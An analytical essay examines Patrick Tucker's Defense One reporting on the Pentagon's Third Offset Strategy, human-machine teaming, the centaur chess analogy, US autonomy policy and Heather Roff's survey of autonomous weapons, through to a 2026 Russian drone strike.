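# Patrick Tucker's reporting on the Third Offset Strategy and human-machine teaming

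## The Third Offset Strategy and the idea of the centaur, 2014–2015

The Third Offset Strategy was a US Department of Defense effort, begun in November 2014, to renew the American military lead over Russia and China. An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's military advantage with a different kind of strength, usually technology. This one relied chiefly on artificial intelligence and on autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. Its leading advocate was Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work. His main idea was human-machine teaming, which divides military work between people and machines so that the pair does better than either alone. He said repeatedly that the machines would help people make decisions, not replace them.

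Patrick Tucker covered the strategy for Defense One, a US trade publication on defence and national security, where he is science and technology editor. His author page at Nextgov, which also carries his articles, lists nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist* and a 2014 book, *The Naked Future*, about a world that anticipates what people will do. A trade reporter writes largely for people who work in defence, and gets much of his material from officials' speeches and interviews. Tucker is a good source for what officials said and when, but a weaker one for whether it was true, because many of the programmes were secret or unbuilt and the people describing them wanted money for them. He also had few competitors. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript from November 2015, the moderator, Thom Shanker, complains that the mainstream media had "woefully under-reported"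 the strategy in its first year.

### Two earlier offsets and the case for a third

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) gave the history of the first two offsets at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank he had run before joining the Pentagon. In the 1950s Soviet forces outnumbered NATO's along the border between the two Germanies, and the United States answered with the first offset, battlefield nuclear weapons, some small enough to hand to battalion commanders. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range nuclear arms, and threatening a nuclear exchange over a tank attack no longer seemed believable. A Pentagon study that began in 1973 proposed either nuclear weapons that a president might actually use or conventional weapons that almost never missed. The Pentagon chose the conventional weapons, and guided munitions became the second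 offset. By Work's account, the Soviet General Staff concluded about five years after a 1977 demonstration called Assault Breaker that such weapons could do the job of tactical nuclear ones.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset strategy on 15 November 2014 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, under the name Defense Innovation Initiative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* reported that he compared its potential to that of the 1950s strategy. He named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing as its technologies, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Hagel resigned nine days later. The plan continued without him, probably because it had never really been his. Roll Call's *Innovation Drives Expected at Pentagon* (2014)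 relayed a Defense News report that called it Work's "brainchild".

Work wanted the strategy because the United States was losing its lead in battle networks, the linked sensors, commanders and weapons through which a force finds and strikes targets. Since the 1991 Gulf War, only the United States had been able to run one on a large scale. Work told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that Russia and China had "very nearly" matched it, with guided weapons that reached as far as American ones. They had also spent heavily on ways to disable the American network through cyber attack, jamming and strikes on satellites, and they would be fighting close to home. Greg Grant, Work's former special assistant, made the same argument to Manea (2025) in *Interview with Greg Grant*, saying that a force that will be outnumbered near the enemy's territory needs some other advantage, and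 that parity in weapons removes the one it had.

Work admitted that the case for AI as the source of the new edge was less certain. He relied on a 2015 summer study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Its members had told him, in his paraphrase, "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point". The early budgets were consistent with an idea still being tested. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, put the request at $18 billion over five years, of which $3 billion was for human-machine teaming. The 2017 portion, $3.6 billion, was under 1 percent of that year's defence budget.

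### Work's five building blocks

In the November and December 2015 talks Work broke the idea into five parts, all of which were to run on a shared network.

The first was learning systems, for jobs that need faster reactions than a human's or involve more data than analysts can read. Work's example was Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, which calculates where each incoming rocket will fall and holds fire if it will hit empty ground. This is a better example of machine speed than of machine learning. He also described research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on aircraft that would work out how to counter an unfamiliar enemy radio signal during the mission. At the time, crews had to bring back a recording and wait for engineers to devise a response.

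Human-machine collaboration, the second block, meant using machines to help people make better decisions. Work pointed to the F-35 fighter, whose computers merge data from all around the aircraft and display it in the pilot's helmet. He said in November that the F-35 "is not a fighter plane" but a flying sensor computer, and that it would win because the machine improved the pilot's choices.

Assisted human operations covered equipment for the individual soldier, such as wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared this assistance to a car's lane-departure warning. He distinguished it from "enhanced" operations, which alter the soldier. He said adversaries were pursuing such enhancements, and that they scared him.

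The fourth block, human-machine combat teaming, involves crewed and uncrewed vehicles carrying out a mission together. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate as a pair, and the Navy had done the same with the P-8 patrol aircraft and the Triton drone. Work wanted to go from several operators per drone to one commander directing a swarm.

The last block was network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, hardened against jamming and cyber attack. For instance, the Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without GPS. Work called this block "autonomous weapons" in November and used both names in one speech in December. The difference matters because "semi-autonomous" in Pentagon usage means that a person has picked the target.

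To show how the parts fitted together, Work imagined seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One flies high, observes the ships' defenses and reports anything new. A learning machine works out a response, the mission commander approves an adjustment, and the next seven missiles launch with altered software. The commander is still involved, but only to accept or refuse a change that machines have devised between salvos.

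### The chess analogy

In November 2015, Work explained human-machine collaboration with a story about chess. In 2005, he said, two amateurs with three personal computers won a $20,000 tournament "against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters". He considered this a bigger deal than the IBM computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Chess players call a human and a computer playing as one side a centaur. Work did not use the word on stage, but Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* applied it to his idea in its report on the speech, and other writers took it up.

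The tournament happened much as he described. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, ordinary club players rated 1685 and 1398. But the grandmasters they beat had computers too. In the final they defeated Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster who was playing with a strong colleague and his own chess programs. The famous upset was therefore a win by one centaur over another, and it mostly showed that the amateurs were better at running their machines. Kasparov drew the same lesson in The New York Review of Books in 2010, writing that a better process for working with a machine had let weak players beat strong ones who also had machines.

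He also reported that the mixed teams in that event dominated the strongest computers playing alone, the claim Work needed for his argument. Later measurements suggest that the advantage was modest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* statistically compares eight such tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008, with computer-only events from the same years, using a newer program to judge each move. The mixed teams chose the program's preferred move more often than the computers did and took 42 of the top 50 places on that measure, but their average error per move was slightly higher.

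Whether human help still improves the best engines is a separate question, and the longest record on it comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any program. When Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th world championship, The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 percent of the games in the final had ended in draws, yet Ljubicic credited his title to feeding the computer better ideas than his opponents did. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd championship, describes wins from about the same period with moves that the engines of the day had overlooked. He writes that engines built on neural networks have since closed most of those gaps. In the 32nd final, he won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with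 ten people sharing the title. It had 126 draws and ten wins, and Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten wins to the death of one player.

Draws between two centaurs do not strictly prove that the humans add nothing, because nobody ran the same engines without them as a control. The engines may now play so well that humans can add almost nothing, which in practice amounts to the same thing. Shoresh (2024) offers some evidence on the other side in *Modeling the Centaur*. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger engine, and trained a third network to recognise which of the two had the advantage in a given position. The results showed high potential, in principle, for the pair to outplay either member alone. However, the judge was also a machine, so the experiment supports mixing two styles of play more than keeping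 a person at the board. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) add a caution that applies well beyond chess: evidence that people play better with AI does not show that the pair plays better than the AI alone.

In 2015, the centaur analogy was becoming outdated but was not yet wrong. It described a period when people and machines happened to be good at different things, but Work used it as though that would last.

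War also differs from chess. Both chess players see the whole board, the rules never change, and an engine can learn from millions of finished games. Commanders have partial and often false information about an enemy who is trying to fool them. Work used this to argue for the human role, saying that automated systems run on old data while a thinking adversary keeps changing its strategy. His point is fair, and it suggests that people may stay useful in war for longer than they did in chess. Hidden information won't keep them useful forever, though, and Kasparov noted in 2010 that programs were already improving at poker.

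The freestyle teams had an hour or more for each game, which weakens Work's conclusion. When Kasparov played with a computer partner under a fast clock, in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov, he found little time to consult it. The Third Offset was meant for a kind of war in which decisions come even faster. An officer who accepts a machine's target may also never find out that it was the wrong one, whereas a chess team learns whether its method worked at the end of the game.

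### Elkus's objections and Work's reply

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, made several of the practical objections soon after the speech, in War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War*. He doubted that the Pentagon could combine human and machine successfully, but he did not favor full automation either. Replacing people to make work easier, he wrote, often creates new problems, and the wish to join human and machine was old and respectable. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had called for "man–computer symbiosis" in 1960, and one of his examples was planning battles.

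Elkus worried first about how people and machines would work together. People have limited attention, and he described the combination as "naturally stupid humans and artificially intelligent but narrow and often brittle computer systems". For the team to work, officers' doctrine and habits of thought would have to be translated into a form that a machine could process, and each side would have to learn how the other reasons. Otherwise, the humans would get lost. He also expected bureaucratic inertia, as well as legal and ethical opposition that would put off the engineers the Pentagon needed. Rivals could get the technology too, since commercial companies were developing it. He recalled that the second offset had alarmed some people at the time, who thought its fast automated systems endangered peace and were beyond anyone's control.

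Work had decent answers to some of this. He conceded that rivals would be "fast followers" and claimed only a temporary lead, which he hoped to extend through the quality of American personnel. He also predicted that authoritarian states would prefer machines that left people out. To counter inertia, he proposed war games and demonstrations before any large purchases, so that the services could work out new ways of fighting along with the new equipment. Grant's recollections still support Elkus on inertia. Grant told Manea that resistance inside the Pentagon was so strong that good ideas stalled unless a senior leader kept pushing them, and that the Army in particular had been slow to take up autonomy.

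Work's best reply on human control is in his interview with Eliason. He said that the human was "central" to the design, and that the model was Iron Man, a person made more capable by a machine, rather than Skynet from the Terminator films. Machines might get authority to act alone in cyber defence, electronic warfare and probably missile defence, where attacks arrive too fast for people to react. In offensive action, people would always decide whether to kill. This position is clear and more careful than the chess story, but it covers only who is supposed to decide. Elkus had asked whether that person could decide well with a machine shaping everything on the screen. Work acknowledged that the Pentagon did not yet understand how to keep people in the decision, and called it "a 20- or 30-year journey".

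### What the rules required

The Pentagon already had a written policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary, the post that Work later held. (The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, and a 2026 order called for another revision.) Its best-known sentence requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot, though readers often take it that way.

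The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and the usual shorthand refers to a loop, the cycle of choosing a target and attacking it:

- With a human *in* the loop, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
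- With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human part in the process.

Even the first category is looser than it sounds. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, although nobody controls it after launch. An operator may also make one decision to strike a group of targets, such as a column of tanks, and let the weapons choose which vehicle each one hits.

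The directive did not ban the third category either. It required senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, and it required realistic testing and trained operators. The government explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single system. Human judgment in this sense covers the decision about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander has exercised that judgment if they send an autonomous weapon into a particular area for a particular period, knowing what it can do and having weighed the law.

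The policy also applied only to weapons, and it exempted cyber operations. Much of what Work was proposing therefore fell outside it, including the learning machines for cyber defence and the software that would sort information and suggest actions to a commander. His statement that people would always make offensive decisions to kill was stricter than anything in the directive. It described what he and his colleagues intended, and later Pentagon leaders could drop it without changing the policy. As Deputy Secretary, Work could also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

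## Reporting on rivals' robots and the American promise, 2015–2016

Work promised that people would always decide whether to kill, which was easy to keep to as long as no enemy gained by letting machines decide. Three articles published between December 2015 and September 2016, at least two of them by Tucker, discussed the possibility that Russia or China would be the first to remove people from the decision.

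### Russian and Chinese robots, December 2015

Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* covered Work's December 2015 speech at the Center for a New American Security. Sputnik (2015), the Russian state news agency, reported on the article on 14 December and named Tucker as the writer.

Work quoted General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, who had said that Russia was preparing for a "roboticized battlefield". Gerasimov thought that Russia might soon create an entire robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations", but Defense One wrote in its subheading that Russia was already "preparing for all-robot fighting units".

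Tucker then offered his own examples of what such a force might look like:

- Uralvagonzavod, the maker of Russia's new Armata T-14 tank, was moving towards machines without crews. Its deputy director, Vyacheslav Khalitov, had promised prototypes within two years.
- Russia's Strategic Missile Forces had announced in March 2014 that they would post armed sentry robots at five missile sites. These could select and destroy targets with no human in or on the loop.
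- China's Harbin Institute of Technology had shown small ground robots that could carry assault rifles, grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons.

Only the sentry robots were clearly autonomous in their use of weapons. People can still drive an uncrewed tank and fire its gun by remote control, and Tucker did not report who would decide when the Harbin robots fired. The two Russian examples were also announcements, one from a company that was trying to sell its tank and the other from a military that had an interest in deterring enemies.

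Work offered what he called a hypothesis about why rivals would go further than the United States. "Authoritarian regimes who believe people are weaknesses", he said, would "naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions". His evidence was that the Soviet Union had intended to completely automate its "reconnaissance strike complex", a Cold War plan for a battle network, but one plan is weak support. The same reasoning could also lead to the opposite conclusion, since a ruler who distrusts his officers may be just as afraid of weapons that nobody can call back.

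Tucker thought Gill Pratt, a roboticist who had worked at DARPA, partly shared Work's view. Pratt had told Defense One that summer that for some years people would be better than machines at deciding whether to fire. He thought the risk that a machine's mistake could make a military situation much worse outweighed the benefit of letting it act alone. In a tense standoff, for example, one wrong shot might start a war, while firing a second sooner might gain very little.

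But Work was making a claim about political systems, while Pratt was weighing consequences that any government would face, including Russia's. If machines come to make fewer and less serious mistakes than soldiers do, Pratt's reasoning will favor the machines.

### The Defense Science Board study, August 2016

In late August 2016, Tucker reported on the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the published version of the study Work had been citing. The Fiscal Times also ran the article, without his name, as *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*. A blog repost, *counter-autonomy technologies, surrogates, and solutions* (2016), keeps his author note and the Defense One address.

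Tucker led with the Board's call for "immediate action" against enemy AI. The Board feared that the Pentagon would repeat what it had done in cyber and electronic warfare, where it had concentrated on attack, neglected its own defences and then paid heavily to patch them. It wanted researchers to build copies of enemy autonomous systems and practise defeating them, and intelligence agencies to give foreign autonomy a higher priority. The technology was already cheap and easy to buy. The Board's examples included a $400 quadcopter on Alibaba with autonomous flight control, a thermal sensor and an advertised payload of one kilogram.

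The Board suggested that American forces could defeat such systems by using deception to confuse software that follows fixed rules, overloading the processors in a swarm, or disrupting the enemy's supply chain. Tucker mentioned deception and overloading but left out the supply chain.

He also reported the Board's finding that the Pentagon's testing methods were inadequate for software that learns. Its behavior changes as it takes in more data, so testers cannot try every case in advance, and a result from before deployment may not hold a few months later. Testers may also have no single right answer to check against, because the software can find a better one than they had in mind. The Board recommended testing throughout a system's life, with a way to restore an earlier version if users found its behavior unacceptable.

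Tucker, using his own example, asked when it would be safe to put a learning system in charge of a howitzer, and wrote that the Pentagon did not yet have the means even to ask. The Board proposed trying the new tests on logistics software first, because experts can quickly judge whether a supply plan is good. This suggests the Board thought weapons would be much harder to test.

Tucker's account mostly matches the study, but he merged two proposals. The Board proposed one group to experiment with commercial technology and, in a separate recommendation, another to practise beating enemy systems. He also made the study sound more alarming than it was. He opened by saying that the United States "could be on the losing side" of an AI arms race, and The Fiscal Times' headline said it was already losing. The Board did warn that commercial AI was advancing faster than the Pentagon's, but it wrote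 of the need to "remain ahead of adversaries", and its main advice was to adopt autonomy faster.

The Pentagon seems to have preferred that advice to the warning. The Defense Science Board's later report, *Task Force on Counter Autonomy*, found a heavy focus across the government on fielding American autonomous systems.

Aftergood (2016), in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, pointed out that the Board's study did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth. The Board also took no position on whether a weapon should be able to kill without a human in the loop, although it wanted people or other machines to be able to step in when something went wrong.

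The Board thought it "certainly likely" that many rivals would have looser rules on lethal autonomy, but gave no source. Tucker quoted the passage. Work had drawn on the same study for his December speech, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence about Russian and Chinese intentions.

### Carter's promise, September 2016

The third article, The Fiscal Times' *Will the US Unleash an Army of Killer Robots?*, may not be Tucker's. It has no byline and no Defense One credit. But The Fiscal Times had also left his name off the August piece, so the missing byline doesn't prove that he didn't write this one.

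*Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says* (Breaking Defense, 2016) reported a promise by Ashton Carter, by then Defense Secretary. When it came to using force, Carter said, "there will never be true autonomy, because there'll be human beings [in the loop]". The reporter added the bracketed words.

The addition matters because Carter went on to compare an autonomous system to a subordinate commander or a piloted aircraft. The person who sends it gives orders in advance so that whatever it does will be lawful, and then wants it to make the best use of the information it finds. A weapon could fit this description and still choose its own targets after launch, with nobody able to stop it. Directive 3000.09 calls such a weapon autonomous, and in the usual shorthand the human would be out of the loop. Carter ruled out only a weapon that acts outside human orders, which is a much weaker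 promise than the headline's "never".

Carter repeated the promise in October, according to The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield*. In GZERO Media's *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*, he said the directive meant there would be no autonomous weapons. The directive, which he had signed, did not require that. Roff and Singer's *The Next President Will Decide the Fate of Killer Robots* more accurately described an "out clause" that let the Pentagon build and use such weapons if senior leaders thought it necessary.

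Carter had a few months left in office. The Fiscal Times warned that the directive was due to expire in 2017, which would leave the decision to Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The policy survived, but the promise never became part of it. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that the new version still did not forbid developing or deploying autonomous weapons.

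### The argument from speed

All three articles suggest that the United States accepts limits on autonomous weapons that its rivals may not. The article on Carter's promise quoted a warning that these limits could put American troops at a decisive disadvantage. Breaking Defense gave speed as the reason, since a robot that has to wait for a person's order may lose to one that can fire at once.

Andrew Hill, a professor at the Army War College, and Joseph Brecher, a retired colonel, had described the choice over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, and Breaking Defense raised it with Carter. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Defecting in this case means letting weapons fire without waiting for a person. If Russia keeps people in control, the United States gains an edge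 by removing them, and if Russia removes them, the United States has to follow or risk losing. Russia's leaders can reason the same way, so both countries may end up with weapons that neither wanted.

The argument works only if removing people makes a force stronger, but Work believed that people and machines together would beat machines alone. If he was right, a rival that removes its people weakens itself, and the United States has no reason to copy it. Hurst (2016) reported in *Should US Unleash War Robots?* that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, worried that Work was too optimistic about human-machine teams and warned that insisting on human control might put American forces at a disadvantage. Army leaders replied that robots without human control would shoot civilians, which is a serious objection to using them but doesn't address Kendall's point about who would win.

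Whether Work or Kendall was right probably depends on the task. Speed matters more than almost anything else in stopping a missile or a computer virus, and Carter expected autonomy to arrive first in jobs such as scanning networks for intruders. Deciding whether a vehicle is carrying soldiers or a family requires more judgment, and a few seconds' delay may do less harm.

Work did not soften his position in public. In October 2016 he told The New York Times that for decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop" (excerpted in Perlongo, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*, 2016). The same article raised the question of whether any standard would hold against an equal enemy with fully autonomous weapons. According to the New America excerpt, Peter Singer, the think tank's specialist on future war, saw a parallel in submarine warfare. The United States entered the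 First World War partly over Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping, but it ordered the same kind of attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Hill, Brecher and Army Colonel Heath Niemi drew a different conclusion. The Fiscal Times quoted their argument that rivals would be most likely to hold back if they knew that the United States could fight with fully autonomous robots. On this view, the Pentagon should build the weapons to deter others from using theirs. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and an absolute promise never to use such weapons would make the threat hard to believe.

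### The arms-race objection

In December 2015, a critic writing for Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, called the American fear of losing its lead a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the Third Offset would bring about the danger it was meant to prevent. Nuclear warheads need rare materials, the critic argued, but the ingredients of AI are easy to get, the knowledge is public and commercial companies develop most of it. The harder the Pentagon pushed, the more likely every side was to benefit from the advances at the same time.

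The critic also objected to treating autonomous weapons as improved guided missiles. A person picks the target for a guided missile, whereas autonomous weapons would be "deciding munitions". The critic also thought preparing for war with Russia or China was the wrong priority when most recent wars had involved insurgents and other irregular forces. The war in Ukraine has weakened that last objection.

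Many researchers shared the worry about an arms race. In a July 2015 open letter, which The Fiscal Times also quoted, AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". They expected these weapons to become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak.

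Work answered that the quality of American personnel would extend the lead. This explains how the United States might stay ahead in a race, but it doesn't address whether the race would make everyone less safe.

A better reply starts from the critic's own premise that commercial companies are driving AI. If they are, rivals will get it whatever the Pentagon does. American restraint could not have stopped the spread of cheap processors and image-recognition software. It might still have affected how quickly other militaries turned them into weapons, and how much pressure their leaders felt to do so. This is the critic's strongest point, but nobody can measure how much difference the Third Offset made.

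### Work's hypothesis since 2016

Later evidence only weakly supports Work's idea about authoritarian states. Khalitov's crewless Armata prototypes were due by late 2017, but even a successful one would not have proved much, because operators could have driven and fired it remotely.

Some people in China have talked about replacing human commanders. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* cites a senior executive at one of the country's largest defence companies, who predicted that an "AI cluster" would replace people in the national command structure. The defence ministry officials it quotes called only for more military AI research, to seize the "new commanding heights" of the battlefield. American officials were saying much the same. An executive's forecast is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership would allow, especially when it concerns something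 his company might sell.

The most direct test came on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised evidence that The New York Times had gathered from Ukrainian officials and investigators. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. They contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation. They said its code also showed which kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise.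 The evidence is detailed, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters examined the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

Investigators believe an operator programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, such as the gas station, and the drone then picked out an object there, such as a propane tank. If so, the description "fully autonomous" is open to dispute. A lawyer could argue that the propane tanks at one gas station are a group of targets selected by an operator, like the column of military tanks that a semi-autonomous weapon may divide up for itself. The Pentagon's definitions might therefore class the drone as semi-autonomous, the category Work and Carter were comfortable with.

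Russia's use of these drones fits Work's prediction, but Ukraine, a democracy, has so far been moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza noted that no deaths from them had been reported. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) found dozens of Ukrainian units already using one company's autonomous drone. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting.

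The incentive in this case probably has more to do with jammed radio links than with distrust of people. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that doesn't need the link can keep flying. The Defense Science Board had listed unreliable communications among the main reasons to use autonomy, which Tucker didn't mention in his article. This reason applies to any army whose signals are being jammed, whether or not its government trusts its soldiers.

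The strike also bears on Pratt's argument about mistakes. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reported that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, spraying the area with shrapnel. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that it had miscalculated its path and that the victims were running for shelter. The failure was in navigation, and a drone with a human pilot can hit a wall too. But Pratt had assumed that whoever launched the weapon would take the harm from its errors into account. Here the error killed Ukrainian civilians, and a government that gives their deaths little weight has much less reason to wait for a more reliable machine.

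## The September 2016 report that weapons were replacing people

Defense One published Tucker's *Report: Weapons AI Increasingly Replacing, Not Augmenting, Human Decision Making* on 26 September 2016, the same month Carter promised to keep people in charge of the use of force. Scholars cite it under Tucker's name, although the Fiscal Times reprint, *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?*, again has no byline. Tucker contrasted the Pentagon's usual case for AI, that it would help people and machines work together, with a survey of existing weapons. He read the survey as showing that the US military more often used AI to replace human operators and, increasingly, human decisions.

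Heather Roff, who held research posts at Arizona State University and Oxford, carried out the survey. She concluded that militaries were not developing autonomy "to fight alongside humans on the battlefield, but to displace them". The trend was stronger among weapons still in development, especially drones. She wrote that despite the Pentagon's talk of "centaur warfighting", militaries that had a capable machine fielded it in place of people.

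Rosenzweig (2016) quoted Tucker's version at length the next day in *AI on the Battlefield*, on the legal site Lawfare. He took the report to mean that AI was indeed increasingly replacing humans in war.

### How Roff counted weapons

Tucker attributed the report to the "Elon Musk-funded Future of Life Institute", a group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, but the institute only funded the work. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project were the two main donors to its grant programme. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* correctly credits Arizona State University, which hosted the database. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes the survey in *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) as part of its joint project with the university.

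The institute, which sponsored the survey, had also published the July 2015 open letter against an AI arms race, so it had already taken a side. Sceptics could check Roff's coding because she used public information, but knowing about the letter would have helped Tucker's readers more than knowing about Musk.

*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) explains how the survey began. Diplomats at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons kept mentioning the same two or three examples, such as Israel's Harpy, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted more data. Roff chose the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France), which together accounted for 74 percent of the world's arms trade. She then identified each country's biggest manufacturers and looked up their weapons that were in service.

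She coded each weapon on about 20 variables, most of them simply 1 if the weapon had a capability and 0 if it did not. Project slides by Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, show how she combined the main variables into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1:

- *Self-mobility* covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and staying in an area for a long time.
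- *Self-direction* covers finding and identifying targets, telling them apart by their images and ranking them.
- *Self-determination* covers the decision to attack, sharing information automatically, setting or changing goals, and learning.

According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Roff told an ICRC meeting in March 2016 that she used yes-or-no coding to avoid the argument over whether a weapon was "autonomous" or only "automatic". A weapon that recognised a target, matched it to a stored library and fired got a 1. So did a ship's close-in defensive gun that sensed, ranked and shot at incoming missiles. This made the coding simpler and easier to repeat, but it hid large differences between weapons. Most specialists treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out.

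Tucker wrote that the study had found 284 current systems with some degree of AI, but Conn describes 284 as the size of the whole database, in which Roff then looked for each capability. The total had been just over 230 in March and was 256 in the slides, so it probably reflects how far she had got more than how common autonomy was. Tucker also gave no figure for all the weapons these countries owned, and without one nobody can say whether 284 is a lot. "AI" is also a generous term for much of what she coded, since the slides use the word "automated" for the capabilities and many of them are decades older than modern machine learning.

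### What homing and loitering take over

Homing was the most common feature in the survey. Roff defined it as a weapon's ability to steer itself to follow a target that either a person or the weapon has identified.

In the simplest case, a soldier sees an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches a missile. The missile's sensor follows a signal from the aircraft, such as the heat of its engines, and the missile corrects course as the aircraft turns. The soldier decides what to attack and when, and the machine only steers. In a later report for his old think tank, CNAS (2021), Work traced this division of labour to an American torpedo of the Second World War that followed the sound of its target.

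Popular Science used the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 to illustrate the dangers of homing. The Buk missile system that shot it down was good at finding aircraft but worse at telling a military transport from an airliner, and the crew may have misread the radar. If so, a person made the fatal decision using poor information from a machine, and neither more nor less homing would have helped.

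Some homing weapons select a target as well as steer toward it. An anti-ship missile may fly to an area, detect several ships and select one according to criteria that someone programmed in advance. The person who fires it chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular ship.

Loitering weapons go further by searching for targets. Before launch, an operator chooses an area and loads a library of target images or radar signals, but may not know whether the area contains any targets. The weapon circles over the area and compares what its sensors detect with the library. If it finds a match, it may report the target and wait for approval, or it may attack at once. A weapon that attacks without approval also selects which object to hit and when.

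Roff called this combination of loitering and matching "a new frontier of autonomy". Few deployed weapons had it, but many in development did. Tucker described drones that mark a target without human guidance, which leaves open who decides to strike it. Roff had told the ICRC meeting that a person might or might not select a loitering weapon's target, so even a perfect count of such weapons would not show how many attack on their own.

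### From a list of weapons to a claim about decisions

Tucker's headline was about decision-making, but the sentence he quoted from Roff was about displacing people from the battlefield, which is a different claim. A cruise missile keeps a pilot out of danger without deciding anything, and a machine can take over a decision from an officer who has never been on a battlefield.

Her indices only weakly support the claim about decisions. According to Conn, most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination, the index that included the decision to attack. Defensive guns that fire by themselves were an exception. Roff also doubted that current weapons "selected" targets. She thought "detection" was often the better word, since they could fire only at things that matched a list a person had given them. Horowitz (2016), a political scientist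 writing that autumn, likewise found that autonomy was widespread in guidance and tracking, but that few systems operated by themselves under human supervision.

The article's opening also narrowed the subject to the US military, although the survey covered five countries and Tucker gave no separate American figures. Because the figures he gave included Russian and Chinese missiles, readers can't use them to judge whether the Pentagon was keeping its word.

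Timing was a bigger problem because the Third Offset was less than two years old, and the 2017 budget year, for which Work had requested funds, began five days after the article appeared. Weapons already in service in September 2016 came from earlier programmes, so they were poor evidence about Work's plan. Many were guided munitions, the second offset's main product, and Roff herself dated the growth of homing and navigation to the 1960s and of target identification to the 1970s and 1980s. Weapons in development were better evidence, and Roff thought the trend was strongest among them, but an experimental drone may never enter service.

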